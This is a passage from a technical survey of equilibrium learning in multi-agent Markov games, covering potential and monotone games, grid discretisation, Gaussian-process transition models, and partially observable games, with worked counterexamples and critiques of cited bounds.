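Mguni and colleagues state that solving a single-agent problem with reward $\phi$ then gives an equilibrium. Their algorithm, SPot-AC, estimates $\phi$ from sampled rewards and trains all players to maximise it. If the estimate of $\phi$ is off by at most $\varepsilon$, they bound the resulting error in value by $\varepsilon(2-\gamma)/(1-\gamma)$, which is $11\varepsilon$ for $\gamma=0.9$. They tested the method on navigation, routing and a duopoly, all with continuous states and actions.

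The two conditions alone do not seem to be enough for the theorem. The term $h_i$ is harmless in a one-shot game, because player $i$ cannot affect it. In a Markov game, player $i$ may be able to steer the state, and the others react to the state. Let states and actions lie in $[0,1]$, let player 1's action become the next state, and let

$$\phi=-(a_2-s)^2-0.1\,a_1,\qquad r_1=\phi+a_2,\qquad r_2=\phi.$$

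Both conditions hold. Maximising $\phi$ makes player 1 choose 0 and player 2 match the state. But if player 1 switches to 1, the state moves to 1 and player 2 follows, which raises player 1's reward by 1 per period, while the switch itself lowers it by 0.1 per period. With $\gamma=0.9$, player 1's discounted gain is 8, so the solution is not an equilibrium. Maximising $\phi$ does give an equilibrium when all the $h_i$ are zero, or when no player can influence the state.

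The class is also narrow. In the two firms' market, higher demand raises each firm's profit in proportion to its own output, so the second condition fails whenever the outputs differ. *Markov Population Potential Game* (2026) calls this condition restrictive and hard to verify in practice.

### Near-potential games

A Markov $\alpha$-potential game relaxes the requirement of an exact potential. It has a function $\Phi$ whose change under any unilateral deviation differs from the deviator's change in value by at most $\alpha$, so $\alpha$ bounds how far the game is from having an exact potential. *Convergence of Decentralized Actor-Critic Algorithm in General-sum Markov Games* (Maheshwari, Wu and Sastry, 2024) uses a version in which the allowed difference is $\kappa\|\pi_i'-\pi_i\|$, so the changes in $\Phi$ and in value must match closely when the policy change is small.

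Every finite Markov game belongs to this class for some $\kappa$, because $\Phi=0$ works with $\kappa=r_{\max}/(1-\gamma)^2$, where $r_{\max}$ is the largest reward in absolute value. Membership is therefore useful only when $\kappa$ is small enough. With rewards between −1 and 1 and $\gamma=0.9$, this choice of $\Phi$ gives $\kappa=100$, although no deviation can gain more than 20. If the game is known, a linear program with infinitely many constraints gives the smallest $\kappa$.

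Maheshwari and colleagues study an actor-critic method in which players see the state and their own rewards. Each player updates its action values quickly and moves its policy slowly towards the action that currently looks best, so this is not plain gradient play. The policies converge to a set where $\Phi$ is at least as high as its lowest value among approximate equilibria of a certain accuracy, but this set can also contain profiles that are not approximate equilibria. If the game has finitely many equilibria and $\kappa$ is small enough, the policies end up near a single equilibrium. The theorem gives no convergence rate, and it assumes that every state can follow every other state whatever the players do.

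The two firms' game shows how loose such bounds can be. Suppose that the firms see demand and that $\gamma=0.9$. If demand moved as though average output were always $1/2$, the firms could not influence it and the game would have an exact potential. Comparing this version with the original gives $\alpha\le2.5$, while a firm's total profit is around 7. The profile that maximises the potential has each firm produce $(2+s)/3$, its one-shot equilibrium output at the current demand. The general theory guarantees only that a firm's regret under this profile is at most 2.5. Direct calculation gives a regret of about 0.0012, because a firm gains almost nothing by holding back output to protect future demand.

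### Monotone games

A game is monotone if the vector $F$ of all players' cost gradients satisfies

$$\langle F(x)-F(y),\,x-y\rangle\ge m\|x-y\|^2$$

for all profiles $x$ and $y$, with $m=0$. It is strongly monotone if some $m>0$ works. No potential is necessary. If $F$ also has Lipschitz constant $L$, one gradient step changes the squared distance to the equilibrium by a factor of at most $1-2\eta m+\eta^2L^2$. This is below one for small $\eta$, so play converges geometrically from any start.

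For smooth costs, a game belongs to this class if the symmetric part of the Jacobian of $F$ has no eigenvalue below $m$ anywhere. The opening example fails this test because it has an eigenvalue of −1, while the two firms' one-shot game passes with eigenvalues 1 and 3. When $m=0$, plain gradient play can still circle the equilibrium, as in matching pennies. Optimistic gradient methods prevent this by using the previous gradient to correct each step.

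The condition rarely still holds in Markov games. *Optimistic Policy Gradient in Multi-Player Markov Games with a Single Controller* (Anagnostides, Panageas and colleagues, 2023) discusses the weaker Minty property, which requires only that some profile $x^*$ satisfy $\langle F(x),x-x^*\rangle\ge0$ for every $x$. This property fails even in a two-player zero-sum game where one player's two actions determine how likely play is to end. The value in that game is the expected reward per period divided by the probability of stopping, and such ratios do not have the required curvature.

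Anagnostides and colleagues recover convergence by weighting the players' gradients differently. Their optimistic method finds a stationary ε-Nash equilibrium in on the order of $1/\varepsilon^2$ iterations, provided that only one player controls the transitions and that every coarse correlated equilibrium yields a Nash equilibrium when each player randomises independently with their individual probabilities from that equilibrium. The first condition is easy to check from the transition rule. The second holds in two-player zero-sum games and in some multiplayer games built from separate pairwise interactions, but it fails in general-sum games such as the earlier one with the coin.

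### Equilibria that attract nearby play

The local convergence theorem of Giannou and colleagues puts its condition on a single equilibrium instead of the whole game. An equilibrium $\pi^*$ is second-order stationary if

$$(\pi-\pi^*)^\top J(\pi^*)\,(\pi-\pi^*)<0$$

for every other profile $\pi$, where $J$ is the Jacobian of the players' reward gradients. This is strong monotonicity at one point, with the sign reversed because players now maximise. It allows any relation among the rewards.

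Convergence is even stronger for deterministic equilibria. In almost all finite games that have one, each player strictly prefers its equilibrium action at every state. The equilibrium is then a corner of the policy set, and gradient steps keep moving the policies towards it. With a small change to the step that projects policies back onto the set, they reach the equilibrium exactly after finitely many iterations, even with noisy gradient estimates. This argument doesn't apply to an interior equilibrium in continuous actions, such as the firms' one-shot output of 0.83, because it isn't at a corner.

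A game can have several attracting equilibria, in which case the starting policies determine which one the players reach. Checking the condition requires the Jacobian at the equilibrium, so a user can check it only for a candidate equilibrium that training has already produced.

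## Discretising continuous games and learning their dynamics

Gradient steps can move players away from an equilibrium even when they start next to it. Discretisation instead replaces the continuous game with a finite one, solves it, and maps the solution back to the continuous game. When every player sees the state, this produces approximate Nash equilibria for general-sum rewards with continuous states and actions, as long as some solver can solve the finite game. If the players don't know the transition rule, they must also learn it from play.

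### From a grid to an approximate equilibrium

Nowak's existence proof groups similar states without constructing the groups. Saldi and colleagues construct the finite game explicitly. For compact state and action sets, the steps are:

1. Choose finitely many grid points so that every state lies within a distance $\delta$ of one of them, and do the same for each player's actions. Assigning each state to its nearest grid point divides the state space into cells.
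2. Average the rewards and the probabilities of moving to each cell over all the states in a cell, using any weights that give every cell positive probability.
3. Find a stationary Nash equilibrium of the resulting finite game. Fink's theorem guarantees that there is one.
4. In the original game, let each player act at every state as it would at the nearest grid point.

Suppose the two firms can see demand, which we divide into ten cells of width 0.1, and can choose outputs of 0, 0.1, and so on up to 1. The finite game has 10 states and 121 pairs of outputs. If demand is between 0.7 and 0.8 and both firms produce 0.8, uniform weights give each firm a profit of 0.92 and a probability of 0.09775 that demand moves to the top cell. An equilibrium gives each firm one distribution over outputs for each of the ten cells. In the original market, a firm uses the distribution for the cell that contains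 current demand.

No player can gain much in the original game by deviating from the finite game's equilibrium, even with a policy that uses the exact state or the whole history. When the other players' policies are fixed, the remaining player faces a single-agent problem in which rewards and transitions vary little within a cell, so the best value it can achieve is close to the optimal value in the finite game. Its equilibrium policy attains that optimal value in the finite game and earns nearly as much in the original.

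This argument does not require taking a limit of equilibria, the step that fails in proofs of exact existence. In the game with A and B, equilibria on finer grids can alternate ever faster between the two actions. The regret still tends to zero, even if the policies do not converge.

The proof needs nearby states and actions to lead to similar next-state distributions. Continuity in total variation is enough, and it makes regret small from every starting state at once. Saldi and colleagues also have a result under weaker continuity, but the mesh it requires may depend on the starting state. Zero-sum games need only weak continuity because their value functions are continuous in the state, whereas values in general-sum games can jump when the equilibrium changes from one state to the next.

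For unbounded states, Saldi and colleagues apply the grid to a large compact region and add one state that represents everything outside it. As the region grows and the grid becomes finer, regret tends to zero uniformly over any fixed compact set of starting states.

### What a finer grid costs

Saldi and colleagues give no rate of convergence, but their argument yields one under stronger assumptions. Suppose that moving the state or a player's own action by a distance $x$ changes its reward by at most $Lx$ and the probability of any event next period by at most $Kx$. If rewards span a range of $R$, each player's regret is at most

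$$\frac{5\delta}{1-\gamma}\left(L+\frac{\gamma KR}{1-\gamma}\right).$$

In the two firms' market, $L=3$, $K=1/8$ and $R=2$. With $\gamma=0.9$ and the ten-cell grid, where $\delta=0.05$, the bound is about 13, although a firm's total profit is only around 7. The true regret over the whole game is less than 0.06, because a firm's output is at most about 0.075 from its best response and the profit it loses in each period is the square of that distance.

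The number of cells is a more serious problem. With cells of width 0.1, a one-dimensional state space has ten cells and a six-dimensional one has a million. In the six-dimensional case, the table of transition probabilities has a trillion entries for each joint action, and halving the cell width multiplies the number of cells by 64.

Estimating such a table can also take a lot of data. *Robustness and sample complexity of model-based MARL for general-sum Markov games* (2021) shows that on the order of $(1-\gamma)^{-4}\alpha^{-2}$ samples for each combination of a state and a joint action, up to logarithmic factors, are enough to find an $\alpha$-approximate equilibrium with high probability. With $\gamma=0.9$ and $\alpha=0.1$, that is about a million samples per combination, ignoring constants. With a million states and 121 joint actions, the guarantee requires more than $10^{14}$ samples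 in total. Neighbouring cells behave alike, however, so a learner can manage with far fewer by using observations from one cell to predict what happens in another.

### Learning the transitions from one trajectory

Mavroforas and Roosta (2026), in *Equilibrium Learning in Unbounded Stochastic Games with Gaussian Transitions*, combine the grid with a model that generalises in this way. They assume that the state moves by

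$$s_{t+1}=f(s_t,a_t)+w_t,$$

where $f$ is an unknown continuous function and $w_t$ is Gaussian noise with variance $\sigma^2$ in each coordinate. The state can be any point in Euclidean space, action sets are compact, and rewards are bounded and known. The method therefore meets every demand except partial observation.

The model of $f$ is a Gaussian process. It predicts $f$ at a new point from observations at similar points, and attaches a variance to each prediction. The variance is small near past data and large far from them. A function called the kernel sets how quickly the correlation between two points fades with distance. The algorithm repeats these steps along a single trajectory, without restarting the game:

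1. Fit the Gaussian process to all transitions observed so far.
2. Build the finite game on the grid, using the predicted transitions.
3. Compute an approximate Nash equilibrium of the finite game and extend it to all states.
4. Let each player draw an action from its own policy, record the next state, and return to step 1.

A central learner carries out the first three steps, so the players need only their own policies when they act.

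Let $\pi^\ell$ be the profile in round $\ell$ and $\hat P_\ell$ the learned transitions, and let $P$ be the true transitions. Suppose that the profiles approach a limit $\pi^*$. If rewards are at most $M$ in absolute value, the main theorem bounds the error in the predicted value by

$$\big|V_i(\pi^\ell;\hat P_\ell)-V_i(\pi^*;P)\big|\le\frac{2M}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\Delta_\ell+\frac{\sqrt2\,\gamma M}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\eta_\ell$$

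for starting states in a chosen compact region. Here $\Delta_\ell$ is the largest total variation distance between $\pi^\ell$ and $\pi^*$ at any state in the region. The term $\eta_\ell$ measures the error in the learned transitions, as the square root of the largest Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true and learned next-state distributions.

For a Gaussian process with a suitable kernel, and with high probability in all rounds at once,

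$$\eta_\ell^2\le d\left(\frac{q_\ell^2}{4\sigma^4}+\frac{\beta_\ell^2q_\ell}{2\sigma^2}\right),$$

where $d$ is the dimension of the state, $q_\ell$ is the largest variance left in the model's predictions within the region, and $\beta_\ell$ sets the width of the confidence intervals. The intervals widen as data accumulate, so the variance must shrink fast enough to outweigh this.

With $M=1$ and $\gamma=0.9$, the constants are 200 and 127, which are large given that no value can exceed 10 in absolute value. For each part to contribute at most 0.05, $\Delta_\ell$ must be below 0.00025 and $\eta_\ell$ below 0.0004. With one state variable and a noise standard deviation of 0.1, the predicted mean of the next state must be accurate to about 0.00006 everywhere in the region.

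### When the selected equilibrium keeps changing

The theorem assumes that $\Delta_\ell$ tends to zero, but this can fail because a tiny change in the model can change which equilibrium the solver returns. Both pure equilibria of the game with A and B give the two players a total payoff of 3. Suppose the game repeats forever, the solver picks the equilibrium with the highest predicted total, and small errors in the learned transitions favour one equilibrium and then the other, so the players keep switching between A and B. With $\gamma=0.9$, player 1's value jumps between 20 and 10, although neither player has any incentive to deviate in any round.

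This matters less if the goal is a profile with small regret. Mavroforas and Roosta show in their proof that the regret of $\pi^\ell$ in the true game is at most $\varepsilon$ plus twice the largest error that the learned transitions cause in the value of any profile. The bound does not contain $\Delta_\ell$, so once the model is accurate, every round yields an approximate equilibrium and a user can stop at any of them.

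The switching would also stop if the solver returned a profile with regret at most $\varepsilon/2$ in the current model and kept it until its regret in a later model exceeded $\varepsilon$. If the learned transitions converge, any profile's regret eventually changes by less than $\varepsilon/2$ between models, so the solver switches at most once more after that. Checking a profile takes little computation, because it only requires solving a single-agent problem for each player.

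### Data, region and experiment

The larger gap is in data collection. An equilibrium requires that no player can gain by deviating, so the model must be accurate even for actions that nobody takes in equilibrium. The algorithm gives players no reason to try such actions. If the first model wrongly predicts that an action leads to a bad state, the players may never try it and so never correct the error. The variance $q_\ell$ then stays large for that action, and the theorem no longer applies. Mavroforas and Roosta leave a data-collection method that guarantees accuracy to future work.

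The bound is also flawed because it measures both errors only at states inside the region, while noise can carry play outside, where the policies may differ. Suppose the next state is standard normal whatever the players do, and the region is $[-1,1]$. A player chooses $a\in[0,1]$ and earns $a$ when the state is outside the region and nothing when it is inside. Two policies agree inside the region, but outside it one always chooses 1 and the other always chooses 0. Then $\Delta=0$ and, if the transitions are known exactly, $\eta=0$. The bound implies that both policies have the same value, but from a start inside the region their values differ by 2.86 when $\gamma=0.9$.

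The bound holds if the errors cover the whole state space. For the Gaussian-process version, a sufficiently large region is enough, because its assumptions keep $f$ bounded. For example, if $|f|\le1$ and the noise has standard deviation 0.1, only a shock of at least five standard deviations can move the state outside $[-1.5,1.5]$. With $M=1$ and $\gamma=0.9$, behaviour outside that interval adds less than 0.0001 to the error.

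Each round also requires computing an equilibrium of a finite general-sum Markov game, which is PPAD-hard. The experiments avoid this difficulty by giving two or three players the same reward, $-\min\{\|s\|^2+\|a\|^2,4\}$. Each player's action moves only its own coordinate of the state. Apart from the cap at 4, the game splits into separate one-player problems, so it does not test conflicting interests or ordinary interaction between players.

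In the two-player test, the error in the predicted value first fell below 0.05 after 151 steps with one kernel and 312 with another. In a separate comparison, both kernels needed 175 steps to bring the error below 0.1 with two players, while with three players one needed 252 and the other 178. Mavroforas and Roosta measured this error at the states the players visited, and did not report regret. They also left the noise variance out of the transitions used for planning. As data accumulate, the learned next-state distribution narrows towards a single point while the true one keeps its width, so $\eta_\ell$ grows instead of shrinking. The experiment illustrates that the model can learn $f$ quickly, but does not test the theorem.

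### Decentralised learning on a grid

*Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Continuous-Space Stochastic Games* (Altabaa, Yongacoglu and Yüksel, 2023) avoids using a central learner, which would need every player's actions and rewards. Each player sees the state and its own costs, but not the others' actions. Each has finitely many actions and divides the state space into its own cells.

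Learning proceeds in long phases. During a phase, each player keeps its policy fixed except for occasional random actions, so every player faces an ordinary single-agent problem. Each uses Q-learning to estimate the value of each action in each cell. At the end of the phase, a player whose policy is not close to optimal against the others switches to an estimated best response. Altabaa and colleagues prove that this new policy is nearly optimal against the behaviour the player has just seen, provided the phase is long enough, the cells are small enough, and every action recurs in every cell. The last condition holds in the two firms' market because demand returns to every cell of positive width.

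A good response to the last phase may be a bad one in the next, because the other players switch too. For example, if two players want to match but currently play A and B, they both switch, to B and A, then switch back, and so on forever. The cycle breaks if each player sometimes skips an update. If the players skip with probabilities 0.25 and 0.75, exactly one of them switches with probability 0.625, so they match after 1.6 updates on average.

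Altabaa and colleagues treat the updates as a Markov chain over profiles of deterministic policies. They show that if the players stop switching, they have reached an ε-equilibrium, with $\varepsilon$ tending to zero as the cells shrink. The players eventually stop if the updates can lead from every profile to an equilibrium. The earlier game with "keep" and "send" fails this condition because it has no equilibrium in deterministic stationary policies. Even when the condition holds, the search may take very long, since a firm with ten cells and 11 outputs already has about 26 billion deterministic policies.

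The proved cases are narrow. One is a team problem in which all players share a cost and their actions do not affect the next state. For symmetric games, a version with random search should work if an approximate equilibrium exists, but Altabaa and colleagues leave that extension to future work. Their simulation uses a two-player team with five cells, so it does not test players with conflicting interests either.

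### Function approximation

A learner can avoid storing a value for every cell by assuming that values have a simple form. In linear function approximation, a value is a weighted sum of known features of the state and action, and the learner estimates only the weights. A few dozen features may replace a million cells if the true values have that form.

For zero-sum games, this approach reaches Nash equilibrium. *Learning Zero-Sum Simultaneous-Move Markov Games Using Function Approximation and Correlated Equilibrium* (2020) keeps an upper estimate of the action values for one player and a lower estimate for the other. Because these estimates differ, the players face a general-sum one-shot game at each state, even though the original game is zero-sum. Finding a Nash equilibrium of that one-shot game would be hard, but the proof needs only a CCE. The algorithm learns a Nash equilibrium of the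 original game from a polynomial number of samples.

With general-sum rewards, the guarantees weaken to CCE. *When Can We Learn General-Sum Markov Games* (2021) obtains Nash equilibria only for Markov potential games and leaves function approximation open. *Refined Sample Complexity for Markov Games with Independent Linear Function Approximation* (2024) and *RL in Markov Games with Independent Function Approximation* (2024) give each player its own function approximation and learn an approximate CCE. Both treat Nash equilibrium as intractable. *Near Optimal Convergence to Coarse Correlated Equilibrium in General-Sum Markov Games* (2025) targets CCE even for finite states and actions.

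*Efficient Model-based Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning via Optimistic Equilibrium Computation* (Sessa, Kamgarpour and Krause, 2022) handles continuous states and actions with general models, including Gaussian processes and ensembles of neural networks. To address the lack of exploration, the method takes each profile of policies and computes the highest value that each player could obtain under any transitions consistent with the data. These optimistic values tend to be higher for unfamiliar actions until the players try them. A solver finds a CCE for the optimistic values, the players use it for one episode, and the new data update the model. If the model's total uncertainty grows slowly enough, the players' average regret tends to zero, and the method finds an approximate CCE after a bounded number of episodes.

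A solver that returned a Nash equilibrium in every round could strengthen this result. Every Nash equilibrium is also a CCE, so the regret bound of Sessa and colleagues would still hold. The players would randomise independently, and a round with small regret would give an approximate Nash equilibrium among the policies that the method allows. But the solver would have to find a Nash equilibrium of a general-sum game over whole policies, in which each player's value assumes the transitions most favourable to that player.

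## What partial observability adds

The grid methods in the previous section work because every player sees the state. Planning with a hidden state is hard even for one agent. With several agents, each must also reason about what the others have seen. Most positive results avoid this difficulty by restricting what each player knows or which players can affect which others.

### Beliefs about the state and about other players

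A single agent that cannot see the state faces a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), which is a POMG with one player. The agent can summarise its history in a belief $b$, its probability distribution over the current state. After it takes action $a$ and receives signal $o$, Bayes' rule gives the new belief:

$$b'(s')\;\propto\;Z(o\mid s')\sum_s P(s'\mid s,a)\,b(s).$$

The agent can then forget the history and plan as if the belief were a visible state.

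In a game, $a$ includes the other players' actions, which the player does not see. Firm 2's output affects tomorrow's demand, so firm 1 cannot update its belief about demand without knowing firm 2's policy and guessing firm 2's signals. But the players are still learning their policies. Becker and Sunberg (2024), in *Bridging the Gap between Partially Observable Stochastic Games and Sparse POMDP Methods*, therefore call beliefs about the state "essentially useless" in such games. They also point out that a POMDP always has a deterministic optimal policy, so a method that only solves POMDPs cannot find the mixed equilibrium of matching pennies.

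If the other players' policies are fixed, player $i$ faces a POMDP whose hidden state is $(s_t,h_{-i,t})$, where $h_{-i,t}$ is everything the others have seen and done. This hidden state grows every period, and its distribution changes whenever another player learns. *Policy Iteration for Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (2014) explains that even a team with a common goal generally has no single belief that summarises what its members know.

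Beliefs about beliefs form a hierarchy. Suppose initial demand is uniformly distributed and firm 1 receives the highest possible signal, 1. Its estimate of demand rises from 0.5 to 0.625. Firm 2 has not seen this signal, so firm 1 expects firm 2's estimate to be only about 0.508. It also expects firm 2 to think that firm 1's estimate is about 0.5005.

These levels affect what the firms do. If both estimated demand at 0.625 and knew it, each would produce 0.875 in a one-period market. With private signals, the one-period equilibrium is

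$$a_i=\frac56+\frac{4}{33}\Big(o_i-\frac12\Big),$$

so firm 1 produces about 0.894. It produces more because its rival probably does not know that demand is high. This simple formula accounts for the whole hierarchy, but in later periods each firm's best output can depend on all its past signals and outputs.

### How hard planning becomes

In 1987 Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis proved that deciding whether some policy in a finite POMDP earns at least a given total reward is PSPACE-complete when the horizon is shorter than the number of states. PSPACE contains the problems that a computer can solve with polynomial memory, and researchers believe that many of them take more than polynomial time. When the agent sees the state, the same planning problem takes only polynomial time.

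Madani, Hanks and Condon showed in 1999 that no algorithm can decide for every infinite-horizon POMDP whether some policy's total or average reward exceeds a given threshold. If rewards are discounted, an algorithm can still find an approximate answer by using a long finite horizon.

A decentralised POMDP has several agents with separate signals and one shared reward. *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman, 2013) proved that finding its best joint policy is NEXP-complete, even with two agents and the same limit on the horizon. NEXP contains the problems whose solutions a computer can check in exponential time. No polynomial-time algorithm exists, whether or not P equals NP, and the worst case probably takes doubly exponential time.

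Their proof uses a tiling puzzle, which asks whether tiles of given types can fill an $n$-by-$n$ grid so that all neighbouring tiles match. The game picks two grid positions at random and shows one to each agent. Each agent names a tile for its position, and the team loses a point if the two tiles could not belong to one valid tiling. An agent that saw both positions could pick two compatible tiles, but agents that each see only one must agree beforehand on a tile for every position. They can therefore avoid all losses only if the puzzle has a solution. For a grid with 1,024 rows and columns, the game lasts about 40 periods, but the agents have to agree on tiles for about a million positions.

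The number of policies grows just as quickly in ordinary games. The table assumes two players, each with two actions and two possible signals per period. A deterministic policy needs only the signals as input, because the player can infer its past actions from them.

| Periods | Signal sequences to plan for | Policies per player | Pairs of policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 4 | 16 |
| 2 | 6 | 64 | 4,096 |
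| 3 | 14 | 16,384 | 268 million |
| 4 | 30 | 1.1 billion | $1.2\times10^{18}$ |
| 5 | 62 | $4.6\times10^{18}$ | $2.1\times10^{37}$ |

This growth is also what lets a small POMG force double oracle through exponentially many rounds.

The NEXP result concerns the best policy for a team. A Nash equilibrium can be much worse than that policy, so it may be easier to find. *Partially Observable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Information Sharing* (Liu and Zhang, 2023) addresses equilibria directly and considers two assumptions, that players share information and that their joint signals are informative about the state. If only one of these assumptions holds, finding an approximate Nash equilibrium or CCE is PSPACE-hard, even in zero-sum and identical-reward games.

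Jointly informative signals are not enough to remove the difficulty of partial observability. If one player sees the state but its actions have no effect, the joint signals reveal the state, yet the other player may still face any POMDP when those signals are not shared. Sharing alone is not enough either, because players who share uninformative signals still face a POMDP together.

### When joint signals reveal the state

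Hidden states also make learning from data harder. Two different models of the game can produce the same signals, and then the learner can't tell them apart with any amount of data. Liu, Szepesvári and Jin rule this out by assuming the game is weakly revealing. For a finite game with $S$ states, they put the probabilities of each joint signal in each state into a matrix and require its $S$-th largest singular value to be at least some $\alpha>0$. Any two different distributions over states then produce different distributions over joint signals.

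The condition can hold even when no player can learn anything about the state from their own observations. Suppose the state is 0 or 1, player 1 sees a fair coin flip (also 0 or 1), and player 2 sees whether the flip matches the state. Neither observation alone gives any information about the state, but the two together determine it, and the condition holds with $\alpha\approx0.71$.

The method keeps every model whose log-likelihood on the data so far is close to the maximum. For each profile of deterministic policies, it computes the highest value each player could obtain under any of these models. It then finds a Nash equilibrium of the one-shot game with those values as payoffs, has the players use it for an episode, and updates the set of models. The number of episodes required is of order $1/\varepsilon^2$ times a polynomial in the size of the game and $1/\alpha$. After that many episodes,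 the policy from a randomly chosen round is an ε-Nash equilibrium with probability at least one half.

This result of Liu and colleagues holds for general-sum rewards, so neither hidden states nor conflicting interests prevent learning from a moderate number of samples. But the method requires a lot of computation. In every episode it has to find an equilibrium of a one-shot game with one entry for every profile of deterministic policies, which is already $1.2\times10^{18}$ entries in the four-period example. The sample bound also depends on the number of joint actions, so it grows exponentially with the number of players.

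If a single step reveals too little, the method can use signals from $m$ consecutive steps, but the resources it needs then grow like $A^m$, where $A$ is the number of joint actions.

The learner must also see all players' signals and actions after each episode, as in a replay. Liu and colleagues construct zero-sum games of size proportional to $L$ in which the regret of a learner without replays grows in proportion to the number of episodes until about episode $2^L$. Regret here is the shortfall from what the learner could guarantee itself if it knew the game. The bound holds even when $\alpha=1$ and the opponent always uses the same known policy.

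The two firms' market is not weakly revealing. For given outputs, the probability density of any sequence of joint signals is a polynomial of degree at most three in today's demand. If a grid divides demand into five or more levels, some distinct mixtures of those levels therefore produce identical data, however many steps the learner observes. But those mixtures also lead to the same expected profits, so the firms have no reason to tell them apart. The weakly revealing condition is sufficient for learning but not necessary.

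### Sharing information

Liu and Zhang reduce the computing time by letting players share part of their histories. In one of their cases, everyone learns all signals and actions one period late, so only each player's newest signal is private. The shared record determines the probabilities of the current state and the newest signals, regardless of the policies that produced it. All players therefore hold the same belief, except for what each learns from its newest signal.

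The players can now plan backwards from the last period. For each possible shared record, they choose prescriptions, rules that map private information to actions. This choice is a one-shot game that everyone understands in the same way. The method requires the shared record to determine beliefs regardless of past policies, a property that Liu and Zhang call strategy independence. This property also holds when players share everything, when only one player's newest signal is private, and in some games with longer delays where at most one player affects the state.

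The number of records is still too large. If players remember everything, the number of shared records times the number of combinations of private information is at least $(OA)^{h-1}$ in period $h$, where $O$ and $A$ are the numbers of joint signals and joint actions. With two players who each have two possible signals and two actions, that is about 69 billion in the tenth period.

To shorten the records, Liu and Zhang assume that the joint signals are γ-observable: two beliefs at distance $x$ must lead to signal distributions at distance at least $\gamma x$. Recent signals then largely override old information, so players need only the latest part of the record. In the five types of game they study, the time and the number of samples are at most

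$$(AO)^{C\gamma^{-4}\log\frac{SHO}{\gamma\varepsilon}}\log\frac1\delta,$$

where $1-\delta$ is the probability of success and $C$ is a constant that they do not specify. This is quasi-polynomial, meaning that the exponent grows only logarithmically with the size of the game. It can still be enormous. With $\gamma=0.5$, $\varepsilon=0.1$, and ten states, joint signals and periods, the exponent is about $158\,C$.

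The method finds an approximate Nash equilibrium only if the game is zero-sum or has identical rewards. For general-sum rewards it finds a CCE or a correlated equilibrium, which is stricter because players must not gain by deviating even after seeing their recommended actions. Backward planning would also produce a Nash equilibrium in a general-sum game if a solver could find one in each one-shot game, but finding one is PPAD-hard in general.

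Sang and Maheshwari extend the idea to infinite horizons in *Nash Approximation Gap in Truncated Infinite-horizon Partially Observable Markov Games*. Private information can also grow without bound, so they keep only the last $\ell$ additions to both the shared and the private records. This gives a Markov game with finitely many states and prescriptions, and any stationary equilibrium of it is an ε-Nash equilibrium of the original game, which may have general-sum rewards.

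The theorem requires strategy independence, and old information must have little effect on three things: the public belief, each player's belief about the others' private information, and what becomes public next. In their example, all players see one controlling player's actions and a noisy public signal of a hidden state. The error is then

$$\varepsilon=\frac{10\,\bar r\,\alpha^\ell}{(1-\gamma)^2},$$

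where $\bar r$ is the largest reward in absolute value and $\alpha<1$ is the forgetting rate. They bound $\alpha$ by how strongly the next hidden state depends on the current one, times the largest ratio between a signal's probabilities in two states. If next-state distributions differ by at most 0.2 in total variation and a two-valued signal is right 70% of the time, $\alpha\approx0.47$. If the signal is right 90% of the time, the formula gives 1.8 and the theorem does not apply. Noisier signals help here because they displace the belief less, whereas γ-observability requires informative ones.

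With $\alpha\approx0.47$, $\bar r=1$ and $\gamma=0.9$, an error of 0.1 requires $\ell=13$. If the public signal, the controller's action and each player's private state all take two values, the truncated game has 67 million states, and each of the other players has $2^{8192}$ deterministic prescriptions. Sang and Maheshwari bound the error of this approximation but do not give an algorithm for solving the truncated game. The two firms also fail strategy independence because they share nothing and their private records include past outputs, whose probabilities depend on their policies.

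Yang and Doan (2026), in *Internal State-Based Policy Gradient Methods for Partially Observable Markov Potential Games*, give a learning algorithm for potential games only. Each player uses a finite-state controller, a policy that compresses the players' shared record into a finite internal state and their private records into others. Each player adjusts its policy by natural policy gradient. If players know exactly how much better each action is than their current policy, the average regret after $T$ iterations is at most order $1/\sqrt T$ plus an error that does not shrink with $T$.

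This remaining error can be large. It depends on $d_b$, the largest total variation distance between the beliefs given the full shared record and those given its compressed version. For example, a game might have two players, $\gamma=0.9$, a potential of at most 1 per period, and ten equally likely combinations of internal state and signal. If the policies always give the best action at least half the probability, $d_b$ must be about one in a million for the error term to be below 1. $d_b$ also does not measure what is lost by compressing private memory, and this loss matters when players share little. The experiments use neural networks and a related algorithm on three identical-reward games, so they do not test the theorem directly.

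### Learning without shared information

Jordan and Kamgarpour's method requires no communication. Besides separate dynamics, they assume that each player's signals describe only its own part of the state. Rewards may still depend on everyone's states and actions, as when several transmitters share a radio channel.

This separation solves the problem of beliefs about others. A player's signals contain no information about the other players, and the others' actions do not affect its state, so each player can compute its belief from its own history alone. For teams whose joint signals determine the state, separation also lowers the complexity of finding the best team policy from NEXP-complete to NP-complete, according to *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems* (2011).

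The rewards must have a potential in every period, meaning that each player's reward is a common term plus a term that depends only on the other players' states and actions. Because the dynamics are separate, the whole game then has a potential too. A player cannot influence the second term, since its actions do not affect the others' states or actions. In the earlier game, player 1 could influence it because player 2 follows the state that player 1 sets.

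Players still need to shorten their histories. Jordan and Kamgarpour assume filter stability, meaning that when two different histories continue with the same action and signal, the distance between the resulting beliefs is at most $1-\rho$ times the previous distance. If $1-\rho=0.9$, an initial distance of 1 falls below 0.01 after 44 steps, because $0.9^{44}\approx0.0097$.

Requiring this for every signal is a strong assumption. If a two-valued state flips with probability 0.2 and a signal reports it correctly 80% of the time, the factor is at most about 0.94. But if the state flips with probability 0.1 and the signal is right 90% of the time, one surprising signal can more than double the distance between two beliefs, so the assumption fails even though the beliefs still converge over many steps.

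The surrogate for the original game is a window game, a Markov game whose state consists of each player's last $m$ signals and the actions between them. To compute a belief from a window, a player starts from a fixed prior and applies Bayes' rule to the window's contents. With rewards between 0 and 1, the window game's values differ from the true ones by at most

$$4H^2(1-\rho)^{m-1}.$$

An equilibrium of the window game is therefore an approximate equilibrium of the original, with regret of at most twice this amount, even against deviations that use the entire history. The 44 steps above limit only the error in the belief. Keeping the regret below 2 in a game of 200 periods takes a window of 115 steps. For a regret of 1 in a game of 100 periods, the formula gives 109 steps, which is longer than the game. With two signals and two actions, even a window of 44 steps has about $1.5\times10^{26}$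 possible contents.

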